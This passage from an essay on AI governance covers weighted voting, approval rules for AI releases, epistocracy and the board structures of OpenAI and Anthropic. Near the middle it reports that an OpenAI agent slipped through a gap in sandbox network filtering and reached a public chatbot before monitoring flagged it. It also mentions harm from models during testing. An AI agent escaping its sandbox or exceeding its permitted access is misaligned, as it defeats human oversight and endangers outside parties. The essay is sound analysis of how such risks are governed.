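Discussion makes people's judgements more alike and so less independent, but it also spreads information and can make each person a better judge. In one of the encyclopedia's illustrations, discussion raises everyone's competence from 0.4 to 0.8. If three voters otherwise stayed independent, the probability that their majority is right would rise from 0.352 to 0.896. Discussion can also spread a mistake, or lead the group to follow one confident speaker. Writing down separate judgements before the meeting takes almost no effort and preserves a record of what people thought before they heard each other. Recruiting people who use different methods should also help, by lowering the correlation between their judgements.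 This is a more modest claim than Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem that diverse groups can outperform abler ones.

### How much weight should an expert get?

If some people are known to be better judges than others, counting every vote equally wastes that knowledge. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, worked out the best way to weight votes. When the voters are independent and the two options are equally likely to be right beforehand, each vote should have a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right, and the option with the larger total wins.

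The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds that the person is right. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the weighted vote adds up the evidence. Somebody who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and somebody who is usually wrong gets a negative weight because the group can learn from them by doing the opposite.

Under this rule, adding weaker judges to strong ones can improve the result. Shapley and Grofman consider two people who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one of the strong judges alone, but the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. The two strong judges decide the weighted vote when they agree, and the other three break the tie when the strong judges disagree.

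A group should sometimes let one expert decide alone. Suppose one person is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 60% of the time. If each vote is weighted by the natural logarithm of the voter's odds of being right, the expert's vote has a weight of 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each, or 1.62 in total. The four can't outvote the expert even when they all agree, so the expert's vote always decides the result.

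That assumes everyone knows how good the expert is. Suppose the expert's accuracy is equally likely to be 90% or 50%, and nobody can tell which. For a single decision, the expert then counts as a 70% judge, with a weight of 0.85, and the best rule is to follow the expert unless all four others disagree.

| Rule | Expert known to be right 90% of the time | Expert known to be right 50% of the time | Equally likely to be either |
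|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the expert | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| Simple majority of all five | 0.786 | 0.648 | 0.717 |
| Best weights given what is known | 0.900 | 0.648 | 0.721 |

The expert would be the best person to decide if they were known to be competent, but under this uncertainty a majority vote is slightly better. Handing the decision over to the expert completely would make sense only if the decider were at least about 84% sure that the expert was the competent kind.

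In the last column, the clever weights add less than half a percentage point over a simple majority. Checking the expert's record would help far more. A decider who knew which kind of expert this was would follow the good one and ignore the bad one, and would be right 77.4% of the time on average. So when competence is in doubt, testing the experts probably does more good than refining the voting rule.

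*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports that doctors' pooled readings of spine X-rays were more accurate than the average doctor's. They were more accurate than the best doctor's in the group only when its members were about equally good. The paper recommends combining opinions when nobody knows how good each reader is.

The weights also need correcting for correlated errors. If all four non-experts based their views on the same newspaper article, they would count as one judge who is right 60% of the time, with a weight of 0.41. Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting voters into blocs whose members tend to err together, letting each bloc reach a view, and then weighting the blocs. Under this approach, a panel with five members from one AI company and one from a university would have closer to two votes than six.

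*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) extends the point about unknown ability to political authority in general. It compares a society to a sum of money handled by investment managers, when nobody can tell in advance which of them are skilled. Giving all the money to one manager leaves the average return unchanged but makes both very good and very bad results more likely. If the society can't easily recover from losses beyond a certain level, the extra bad results do more damage than the extra good ones can repair.

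Defenders of centralisation have long replied that a society with only a few powerful posts will take more care over who fills them, as imperial China did with its examinations. Sah answers that candidates learn to pass the test, and that selection methods change more slowly than the abilities a society needs. The second point seems especially relevant to AI, where the useful knowledge changes within a couple of years. The comparison with splitting a fund among investment managers works less well for AI, because a bad manager loses only one share of the fund. If ten authorities could each approve a dangerous AI system, one authority's mistake might harm the people under all ten.

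### One approval or two?

Besides voting, an organisation can combine judgements by requiring everyone to agree or by letting any one person go ahead. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared these two approaches in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. In what they call a hierarchy, a project needs approval from one manager and then another, while in a polyarchy either manager can approve it alone.

Suppose two independent reviewers assess AI systems before release. Each passes a dangerous system with probability 0.2 and a safe one with probability 0.8.

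| Rule | Dangerous systems released | Safe systems released |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 80% |
| Both must approve | 4% | 64% |
| Either can approve | 36% | 96% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row, and only the rule differs. Which rule is best depends on how common dangerous systems are and how much harm they do. If 100 systems come up for review and five are dangerous, allowing either reviewer to approve, instead of requiring both, releases about 30 more safe systems and 1.6 more dangerous ones. The two rules do equally well if a dangerous release does 19 times as much harm as a safe release does good. Above that ratio, requiring both approvals is better. Above about 300 times, even two approvals are too little evidence to justify a release.

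Much of the argument over licensing is about that ratio. Two people can agree completely about how good the reviewers are and still disagree about how many approvals to require. Someone who thinks the worst outcome is an embarrassing chatbot will want one at most, while someone who thinks it is the loss of human control will want several, or will consider no number enough if the reviewers approve a fifth of the dangerous systems.

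Larger committees allow finer choices about how many approvals to require. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, worked out how much consensus a committee should require, and Sah later gave an explicit formula. The committee should require the smallest number of approvals that makes a project's expected value positive. With five reviewers as good as those above, each approval multiplies the odds that a system is safe by four and each rejection divides them by four. If releasing everything would do about as much harm as good, three approvals are enough. The committee should require four once the expected harm of releasing everything is more than four times the expected benefit, and all five once it is more than 64 times. Adding two members to the committee raises the required number of approvals by one.

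The United States used both arrangements in 2026. When the government was approving each customer for GPT-5.6, OpenAI and the government both had to agree before a customer could use the model. But developers could decide alone whether to train a model or use it internally, so any one of several companies could go ahead even if the others thought it reckless. The more companies there are, the more likely it is that at least one misjudges the danger, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

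Requiring two approvals helps less when the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, the level that Kohli found among AI models, two approvals would let through about 10% of dangerous systems, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. If the reviewers always agreed, the second review would only add time. A government that wants an independent second check therefore needs its own tests, or at least its own people running the tests, rather than a summary from the company.

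Reviewers may also change their standards to suit the structure. Sah points out that a manager who can approve a project alone ought to be stricter, since no one else will check it afterwards and the other manager may already have rejected it. In a hierarchy, each manager can reasonably be more lenient. But each may leave the careful checking to the other, and the figures in the table would then overstate how well the two-approval rule works.

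A serious argument for giving more people the power to approve ideas is that any one reviewer may reject a good one. Sah thinks reviewers are especially likely to do this when an idea is unfamiliar, because they have few past cases to compare it with and personal bias can influence them more. Nearly every big office-equipment company failed to see a market for photocopying, but Xerox saw one. Two economics journals rejected Black and Scholes's paper on pricing financial derivatives, now a classic, before one of them reversed its decision. If there had been only one company or one journal, photocopying or the paper might have taken much longer to reach the public.

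Frontier AI is unfamiliar in this way, so a strict licensing system could easily block things that would have been very useful. But when a photocopier fails to sell, the loss falls mostly on its investors. The case for many independent approvers is strong when the worst possible loss is small and falls on those who took the risk, but much weaker when a single wrong approval could do irreversible harm.

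### How well do the models fit decisions about AI?

Deciding whether to release a system involves questions of value as well as fact, and philosophers disagree about whether questions of value have right answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that moral facts of some kind would be enough for a jury theorem, as long as they don't depend on the vote. It also holds that political questions are more often ambiguous than unanswerable. For example, voters in a presidential election may be judging who would best serve the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences.

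Shapley and Grofman offer three replies to people who doubt that competence can be defined. The first is to define the right answer as whatever a majority of an infinitely large electorate would choose. This works, but it turns voting into a way of measuring opinion, so experts have no special claim to extra weight. The second is to judge competence by people's track records. The third is to have the experts rate each other and combine the ratings. This is workable, but it measures reputation, and in a field whose members share a bias, the people with the best reputations may be those who hold it most strongly.

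Track records are the best of these, and for some purposes a short one is enough. Starting from even odds, three correct calls in a row would make a decision-maker 85% sure that the expert in the earlier example was the kind who is right 90% of the time, which is enough to hand over the decision. Smaller differences take much longer to detect. To establish with odds of 20 to 1 that a judge is right 70% of the time rather than 60% would take about 140 scored decisions, or more than eleven years for a regulator that reviewed one new frontier model a month.

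Many of those decisions could never be scored, because a regulator that blocks a system will probably never learn whether it was safe. A reviewer who rejected everything would have no visible failures. The most important error, releasing something catastrophic, might be discovered only when nobody is left who could use the information. As a result, nobody can estimate p well for decisions about powerful AI, so the optimal weights, which depend on p, mostly can't be calculated.

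The models also assume that everyone wants the right answer, which isn't a safe assumption about companies, or about ministers before an election. Delegating to an expert who wants a particular outcome is a different problem from delegating to one who is sometimes mistaken, and adding up votes doesn't solve it. Even people with good motives may try less hard as the group grows, because each feels less responsible for the result.

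Some of the advice still applies because it doesn't depend on knowing p. A government can make sure its reviewers have separate sources of information, and require more approvals where a wrong release would do more harm than a wrong refusal. It can also score its advisers on short-term forecasts, such as whether a system will pass a particular hacking test within six months. That would show who is good at short-term forecasting, but not necessarily whom to believe about the larger dangers, on which accurate short-term forecasters disagree.

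## Does knowing more give someone the right to decide?

Suppose that scoring people's forecasts worked, and after some years everyone could see who was best at judging whether an AI system is safe to release. Letting that person decide would be a form of epistocracy, a system that distributes political power according to knowledge. The most influential objection to epistocracy is that, although some people know better than others what should be done, this doesn't give them the right to rule.

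### The case for giving the knowledgeable more power

In *The Republic*, Plato compares a city to a ship. The captain is big and strong but a little deaf, short-sighted and not much of a navigator. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to navigate, and they are ready to cut to pieces anyone who thinks it can be taught. They drug the captain, seize the ship and praise whoever helped them as an able seaman. Only one person has studied the seasons, stars and winds, and the sailors dismiss that person as a star-gazer. Plato argues that philosophers are useless in politics for the same reason, because nobody will use them. He thinks people who need governing ought to go to someone who can govern, just as a sick person ought to go to the doctor.

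Plato's story of the ship shows well how hard it is for a crew to recognise a good pilot. It is less convincing about what the pilot knows, because someone can know how to reach a port without knowing which port the passengers should want. Plato thought philosophers would also know which goals to pursue, because they would understand what is truly good. Anyone who doubts this can still use an expert's skill while choosing the goal themselves. Plato also feared that the most gifted people become the worst when badly brought up, and that flatterers would surround a promising youth, hoping to use his future power.

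John Stuart Mill, the Victorian philosopher, offered a milder version in *Considerations on Representative Government*. He held that everyone with a direct interest in a decision has a claim to a voice in it, but not to an equal one. If two business partners disagree, one has to give way, and Mill thought it should be the one with the worse judgement. He therefore proposed giving nearly every adult a vote and educated people two or more. He thought that denying someone any say was an insult, but that only a fool would resent another person's opinion counting for more.

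Mill admitted that nobody can tell which of two individuals is wiser, but thought groups could be roughly compared. He rejected wealth as a test and suggested university degrees, professional qualifications and skilled occupations held for about three years. Anyone, however poor, could also earn the extra votes by passing a voluntary examination. Mill wanted each class to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason." He thought the educated should never have enough votes to outweigh everybody else, because they too would pass laws in their own interest.

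These extra votes are a crude form of the weighted voting in the jury models. Both depend on how good each voter is, which is unknown. *Mill on Voting* also explores a tension in Mill's position. If people's votes are justified by what they contribute to good government, it isn't obvious why a very bad voter should have a vote at all.

The American philosopher Jason Brennan accepts that conclusion. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan 2011) starts with the people who are subject to power instead of those who might deserve to hold it. If a jury convicted someone without listening to the evidence, or because of a conspiracy theory, or because the defendant is a Muslim, enforcing the verdict would be unjust even if the defendant were guilty. Brennan uses such cases to derive a competence principle: it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their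 prospects significantly, through decisions made incompetently or by incompetent or morally unreasonable people.

One reason for the principle is that nobody should expose others to undue risk. A doctor who chooses a drug by reading the letters in burnt alphabet soup wrongs the patient, even if the drug turns out to be right. Brennan thinks that many voters choose governments about as carelessly, and cites research finding that voters punish politicians for bad weather. He proposes a voter exam on basic social science and the candidates, which one American state could try first.

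Brennan was writing about governments, which force people to obey. A company that releases a dangerous model doesn't force anyone to obey, so the wording of his principle doesn't quite cover it, but his reasoning about undue risk still applies. If OpenAI's managers did dismiss their employees' warnings about unmonitored tests, that decision was wrong when they made it, whether or not any agent later escaped.

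### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund breaks the argument for epistocracy into three claims: some political decisions really are better than others, some people know better than others which ones they are, and this knowledge justifies giving those people authority. Estlund accepts the first two claims and rejects the third.

Authority here means the power to put other people under a moral duty to obey. Estlund distinguishes it from legitimacy in a narrow sense, the moral permission to enforce a decision because of how it was made. Knowing the right answer gives a person neither authority nor legitimacy. A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority must come from somewhere else. Expertise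 seems a poor candidate, since it doesn't by itself give a doctor the right to operate.

In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund asks what would follow if whoever knew best were allowed to rule. Catholics would have the right to govern everyone else if Catholicism were true, and if they were powerful enough, they could settle that question by themselves. The argument is no better when applied to economists or AI companies. Even an AI system that outperformed every human expert would need some further claim to authority.

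Estlund instead proposes a qualified acceptability requirement, under which nobody has authority or legitimate coercive power over another person without a justification that could be acceptable to all qualified points of view. A qualified view can be wrong, but it can't be, for example, crazy or vicious, so a racist's objection to equal citizenship carries no weight. Estlund doesn't say exactly where the boundary lies, which leaves a large gap in the theory. In a dispute about AI, someone would have to decide whether it is reasonable to believe that AI will probably kill everyone, or that it certainly won't, and some people in each camp would like to disqualify the other.

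In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) argues that a decision-making body must be reasonably competent to have a right to rule, but that being the most competent body available doesn't give it that right. If fairness were all that mattered, a country could replace its elections with coin tosses, which treat everyone equally because no one has any influence over the result. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer may not free a prisoner just because the jailer thinks the jury made a mistake. The verdict is binding, within limits, because the procedure tends to get the right answer and people with very different outlooks can see that it does.

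Brennan replies that his argument requires only that incompetent people shouldn't be bosses, not that experts should be. He grants, for the sake of argument, that reasonable people would object to any particular voter exam. But they could also object to the voting age, since some seventeen-year-olds know more than many adults, and countries tolerate that small injustice. He considers enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries a much larger injustice. He concludes that if every available system is somewhat unjust, the exam is the lesser evil.

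This is a fair challenge to anyone who compares epistocracy with an ideal democracy. But the voting age is a poor comparison, because children eventually reach it. A voter exam could exclude the same poor families for generations, even if each member were free to study for it. And disqualifying enough incompetent people would put the experts in charge after all.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's requirement doesn't rule out extra votes for some citizens, because equal voting also needs a justification, which reasonable people might reject. Estlund answers that unequal votes add a further element of rule by some people over others, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants them. That seems right for elections, but a neutral starting point is harder to find for an AI release, because letting a company go ahead imposes a risk on the public and stopping it can deprive patients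 of a treatment.

Another reply to epistocracy doesn't need the requirement. *Authority and Expertise* argues that the only plausible reason to obey an expert is to make up for one's own unreliability or similar failings. Obedience is justified only if it doesn't bring back much the same problem. Even if Plato's sailors had been sober and polite, they would have had trouble judging which expert to obey. Someone who can't judge whether a model is safe may be no better at choosing an expert, particularly when forecasters with equally good records disagree about the long-run danger.

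### Who writes the test?

Any epistocracy needs a way to identify competent people, but even a test that measures the right thing can select the wrong people. Estlund calls this the demographic objection. Education might improve political judgement, but the most educated people might also tend to have some bias that does more harm than their education does good. A government could correct for race, sex and class by choosing a representative group from among the educated, but not for biases that nobody has thought of or knows how to measure. Estlund claims only that it is reasonable to worry about such biases, not that they exist. Under the acceptability requirement, that worry is enough to defeat the proposal.

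Many of the people who know most about frontier AI models work for the companies that build them, and may own shares in those companies. Choosing decision-makers by a test of technical knowledge would therefore also favor people with a financial interest in these companies.

Someone can also know a lot and do badly on a test, or know little and do well. Estlund notes that parents do rather poorly when pollsters ask them factual questions about raising healthy, educated children, but it doesn't follow that they are bad at raising them. In Brennan's own example, Sally knows nothing about the candidates but votes the way her clever and reasonable sister does. She might be a perfectly competent voter even though she would fail the exam.

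Brennan also concedes that a ruling party might design the voter exam to exclude its opponents' voters, and that interest groups might fight for control of the agency in charge. He accepts, too, that the countries with the most to gain from a good exam are the least likely to run one well. He hopes citizens would watch the exam closely, since people get angry about attempts to stop them voting.

The history of excluding less educated voters is discouraging. In the South, literacy tests and poll taxes kept Black Americans, and many poor whites, from voting. Drawing on the economic historian Gavin Wright, Christiano (2019) reports in *Democracy, Participation, and Information* that Black disenfranchisement led to a steep loss of money for schools and other public services. Much of that money returned soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. These voters often had little schooling, but they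 evidently knew enough to use the vote to their advantage.

Christiano adds that democracies have generally governed much better than any regime that has described itself as an epistocracy. That is weak evidence against Brennan's exam, which is a modest change to a working democracy. The Southern tests are a closer comparison. Officials could use them dishonestly because a competence test gave them a respectable reason for turning people away, which weakens the defense that the tests were simply dishonest. A government that lets only approved experts advise on AI would need to explain how it approves them, and whether a critic of the government or of the leading companies could be approved.

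Even an honest exam for voters might not achieve much. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* points out that restricting the vote can't guarantee a competent decision. It puts more of the duty on political parties, because if every party offers sound policies, voters can choose competently without knowing much.

### Citizens choose the aims, experts find the means

The American philosopher Thomas Christiano has a more detailed plan for using expertise without handing over power. In a chapter of *Deliberative Systems* (2012), he argues that citizens are in charge as long as they choose the society's basic aims, meaning its fundamental values and the trade-offs between them. People learn about their own interests and values in ordinary life, but few have time to learn economics or the details of policy as well, because they have jobs and families. So under his plan, citizens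 vote for parties that offer different packages of aims, legislators bargain over those aims, and experts and officials work out how to achieve the ones agreed on. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values Only Voting* (2017) notes that this limits what voters decide but leaves the government as powerful as before.

Politicians then have to use knowledge that they don't understand. Christiano suggests that the expert community should act as a filter. It rules out theories with no serious support among experts, and politicians may choose any of those that remain, even if they can't explain why one is better than another. He describes four things that help to keep the experts honest and the politicians faithful:

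- Solidarity: experts who share a party's aims have a reason to serve them well.
- Overlapping understanding: an economist can explain a theory to a policy analyst, who explains most of it to a legislator or journalist, who explains some of it to voters.
- Competition: rival parties employ their own experts, who look for each other's mistakes.
- Sanctions: an expert who is caught in a clear error loses reputation, and a politician who ignores good advice may lose office.

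Christiano thinks citizens can do more than choose aims. They can tell researchers which problems to study, and can sometimes notice that a theory doesn't fit their own experience. He also warns that if one group pays for most of the research, the findings may come to reflect that group's interests and background. This is a reason to worry about relying on experts employed by AI companies.

### How much risk is acceptable?

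Releasing a powerful AI system is a hard test of this arrangement. Suppose a new system for medical research would save 5,000 lives, but releasing it carries some chance of an accident that would kill a million people. One group of respected experts puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 50, so the expected number of deaths is 1,000 on the first estimate and 20,000 on the second.

If the public only wants to save as many lives as possible on average, the release is worthwhile when the chance of an accident is below 1 in 200. One of the two estimates is above that threshold and the other is below it. Christiano's rule would let a minister use either, since both have expert support, and a minister who wanted the release would choose the lower one. This may be tolerable for the minimum wage, where voters can see what happens and reverse the policy, but it is much less tolerable when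 the accident can't be undone.

Now suppose the public wants the expected benefits to be at least ten times the expected losses. The highest acceptable chance drops to 1 in 2,000. Both estimates exceed that, so the minister can reject the release without knowing which expert is right. A clear decision about values can sometimes settle a case even when experts disagree about the facts.

Citizens could also choose in advance what the government should do when experts disagree. They might tell it to act on the most pessimistic estimate that passes the filter. This is a choice about which mistake would be worse, so it belongs with the aims. But one pessimistic group with good credentials could then block nearly everything.

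The filter may exclude few theories in this field. It removes only those without serious support, and where experts are as divided as the two camps at the Georgetown workshop, a very wide range of theories will pass. Competition between experts is also weak, because outsiders depend on the developers for much of what they know.

Risk estimates also depend on value judgments, and experts who make those judgments quietly are choosing aims. Someone has to decide whether to count only deaths or also lost jobs and weakened elections, and how many years ahead to look. If a rival is likely to release a similar system in three months, one analyst might say that a company adds very little risk by releasing its own now. Another might say that the company is responsible for what its system does, whatever its rivals are planning.

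Facts also affect how much risk people will accept. Someone might accept a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster for a cure for cancer but not for better advertising, or might refuse if the people in danger got none of the benefit. Citizens can't sensibly set an acceptable level of risk before they hear what a system is for. Christiano's division of labour therefore works better over several rounds, in which experts give a range of estimates and list the choices behind it, citizens or their representatives respond, and the experts recalculate. The record of citizens' assemblies helps to show whether ordinary people can do their part well.

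### Should AI be more democratic?

People who want to "democratize AI" often mean different things. *4 ways to think about democratizing AI*, which summarises work by Elizabeth Seger, separates letting more people use AI, letting more people help build it, sharing its benefits widely, and making decisions about it democratically. A company can let more people use AI by giving its chatbot away. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* objects that such access is only a small part of democracy, which also requires a fair and equal procedure for making decisions of public concern.

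In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes a strong version of the democratic demand, that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He raises five objections. The demand is weakly grounded, because it doesn't answer a real need for legitimation, and it duplicates existing institutions. Participation takes time and money, which can itself create injustice, and participants may have moral blind spots of their own. Participation is also the wrong remedy for the injustices that make people ask for it. Himmelreich would rather make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic.

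Much of this is persuasive for everyday AI. Nobody needs a public meeting about a spam filter, and if people with free time and strong opinions dominate the meetings, the result may be less representative than an ordinary parliament. The objections are weaker for frontier models. Legitimacy is a far more pressing question for a system that could injure people who have never used it than for a film recommender. Public participation in decisions about whether to train a model wouldn't duplicate an existing institution, because companies make those decisions themselves in all four of the legal systems compared earlier. Companies and regulators also have blind spots. The burden of consultation is a good reason not to consult everyone about everything, but a much weaker reason not to consult some people about a few very large decisions.

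In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they regard as plausible-sounding misconceptions. They also acknowledge that people still disagree about what democratizing AI means, and some of the quarrel with Himmelreich seems to come from this. He wants democratic institutions to govern AI, and few of his opponents want a public vote on every training run. The real disagreement is over whether the existing institutions are good enough. The White House's decision to keep its testing framework secret is one reason to doubt that they are.

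According to an essay from Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, companies can present a decision as purely technical when it also involves values. The release example shows that they can easily do this without intending to deceive.

### When the worst case is a catastrophe

Brennan's argument from undue risk gets stronger as the possible harm grows. If it is wrong to let a careless jury decide one person's fate, it is worse to let a careless body decide the fate of millions. The argument supports requiring whoever decides to have seen the test results, heard from critics and understood what could go wrong, but it doesn't show that any particular group of experts should rule.

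The people exposed to the risk also have a stronger claim to a say. Mill based the right to a voice on having a direct interest in the outcome, and people who might die have the most direct interest. Voters can usually punish a bad decision at the next election, but a catastrophe might prevent that election, so they need a say beforehand. Many of those at risk live in other countries and have no vote over the company or government in charge, so a national majority can't consent on their behalf.

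Mill made an exception when a person's voice would endanger "the safety of the whole", and a government might use this exception to keep the public out of decisions about AI. Some emergencies do require action within hours, which leaves no time to consult everyone. But releasing a new model is rarely that kind of emergency, and the people who declare an emergency are often the ones who would gain power from it.

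Estlund's theory of normative consent offers a better argument for deferring to competent bodies. He thinks an authority can bind people who never agreed to it if refusing would have been morally wrong. Refusal is harder to justify when it would put millions of other people in danger. Even so, the duty would be to accept a procedure whose reliability people with different outlooks can recognise, and it wouldn't extend to a laboratory that offers mainly its own assurances as evidence of its good judgement.

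One way to respect both claims is to require two kinds of approval for the most dangerous releases. A technically competent body would have to find the risk below a set limit, and a body answerable to the people exposed would have to set that limit and accept the remaining risk. Experts could stop a release the public wanted, but couldn't impose one the public had refused. This would sometimes delay a system that could have saved lives. The delay is easier to defend when it can be corrected later if it proves mistaken, but a mistaken release can't.

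## Should the companies that build AI decide?

A developer already has much of the evidence that a technically competent approving body would need, and in most cases it also gives the approval. This arrangement arose by default, because the laboratories existed before there were rules for them. There are decent arguments for keeping at least part of it.

### Knowledge and speed

Besides seeing new models first, companies control the computers those models run on, so they can switch a model off without going to court. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent meant to look up information inside a sandbox found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and alerted human reviewers three minutes later. Within days the company had stopped training its newest models.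 It is hard to imagine a regulator acting this quickly.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, argues that nobody can run a military campaign by issuing regulations, because field commanders have to use their judgement as circumstances change. If AI advances very quickly, many decisions about it will need the same kind of discretion, and the outcome will depend more on the values and competence of the people in key posts. That is a reason to have somebody in the laboratory with the power to act, though not necessarily an employee. Bostrom suggests that governments could place their own representatives inside the company.

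The need to act quickly is also a better reason to let companies stop a model than to let them release one. A model that is attacking outside websites has to be stopped within minutes, but a launch can usually wait a few weeks.

The companies' advantage in knowledge will probably grow. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to sell some of them. The most valuable use may be automating AI research, which would help the leading company extend its lead and give it a reason to keep its methods secret.

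### Who pays for a mistake?

Suppose a release would earn a company $20 billion, with a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, far more than the profit. But shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. OpenAI was reportedly seeking funds in September at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A 1% chance of losing all of that is an expected loss of $14 billion, so the shareholders would still expect to gain $6 billion from the release.

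Customers usually get more from a product than they pay for it. A company has little reason to count that extra benefit, so in principle it could be too cautious. For most software, too much caution may well be a bigger problem than too little. But too little caution becomes more of a concern as the worst case gets worse, because shareholders can lose only what they invested, however large the damage to others.

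Executives care about more than money, and some are plainly worried. Basu reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But these companies have competitors, and Bostrom notes that if one developer gives up a profitable product because it would harm society, another may sell it.

Anthropic's prospectus shows how strong this pressure is. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the company will let evaluators work inside it but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Mowshowitz reads the business plan as centered on using AI to improve AI, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. So Anthropic is telling investors that it depends on automated AI research, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants limits on that research. Amodei can sincerely hold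 both views, which is more or less why he wants the limits to apply to everyone.

Most of the people at risk from AI have little influence over the companies that build it, which answer to their shareholders, their customers and, to some extent, their staff. Austin cites polls in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. Polls like these are a rough guide to what people would choose after thinking about it, but companies don't have to take them into account.

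Developers know about these problems, and the two best-known AI start-ups both tried to build a check on commercial pressure into their own structure.

### OpenAI's board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. When it later set up a business to raise money, the non-profit's board kept control. The directors' duty was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Investors had no seats on the board, which could dismiss the chief executive.

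On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of the roughly 770 staff signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them had money at stake, because the dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

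The evidence is more mixed than the common account, in which a safety board lost to commercial interests. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's removal for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from the old board's concern about product safety. It also found that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board wasn't getting enough information to oversee the company.

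The legal power of OpenAI's board turned out to be of little use. The board could dismiss Altman, but it couldn't stop the staff from leaving with him or Microsoft from hiring them. The directors also made things much harder for themselves by not explaining the decision to the people whose support they needed.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its non-profit's control of the business. It dropped the idea in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that made the business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside returns to shareholders. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft received about 27%. The directors must consider only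 the mission when they decide safety and security questions, and a foundation committee chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter can halt a release.

The new design looks better than the old one because a committee might use its power to hold back a single model, whereas a board will hardly ever try something as drastic as sacking the chief executive. But the foundation and the company started with nearly the same directors, so the foundation's independence in a dispute is doubtful.

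A veto over releases also comes too late to prevent harm that models do during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The new structure was already in place when managers reportedly put the release schedule ahead of employees' warnings about those tests. Görgen adds that employees identified Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as the person responsible for day-to-day security decisions. In 2025, Stix and colleagues had recommended controls closer to the work, with a board to oversee decisions about internal use and a team to monitor that use and enforce the rules.

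### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose most of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the trust could appoint four of the seven directors shortly before the company's stock market listing. The ordinary shareholders had chosen two, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, and the investors with preferred shares had chosen one.

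But one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May, so until at least late October its appointees held only three of the six filled seats. That wasn't a majority, and Amodei, as chief executive, usually had the casting vote in a tie. The trust could have restored its majority by appointing somebody. Its governing agreement wasn't public either, so outsiders couldn't tell what might limit the trust's powers or how shareholders might dissolve it.

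The November listing made the structure more complicated. Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only Class A was for sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | General matters, one vote per share |
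| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | The seven founders, through one jointly owned share | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |

If most of the seven founders agree, they can outvote all the other shareholders combined on general matters. They can also elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. According to Ifeng's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, employees may get to vote on one of the trust's four directors. If the trust picks that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse to approve the decision and refer it to the employees.

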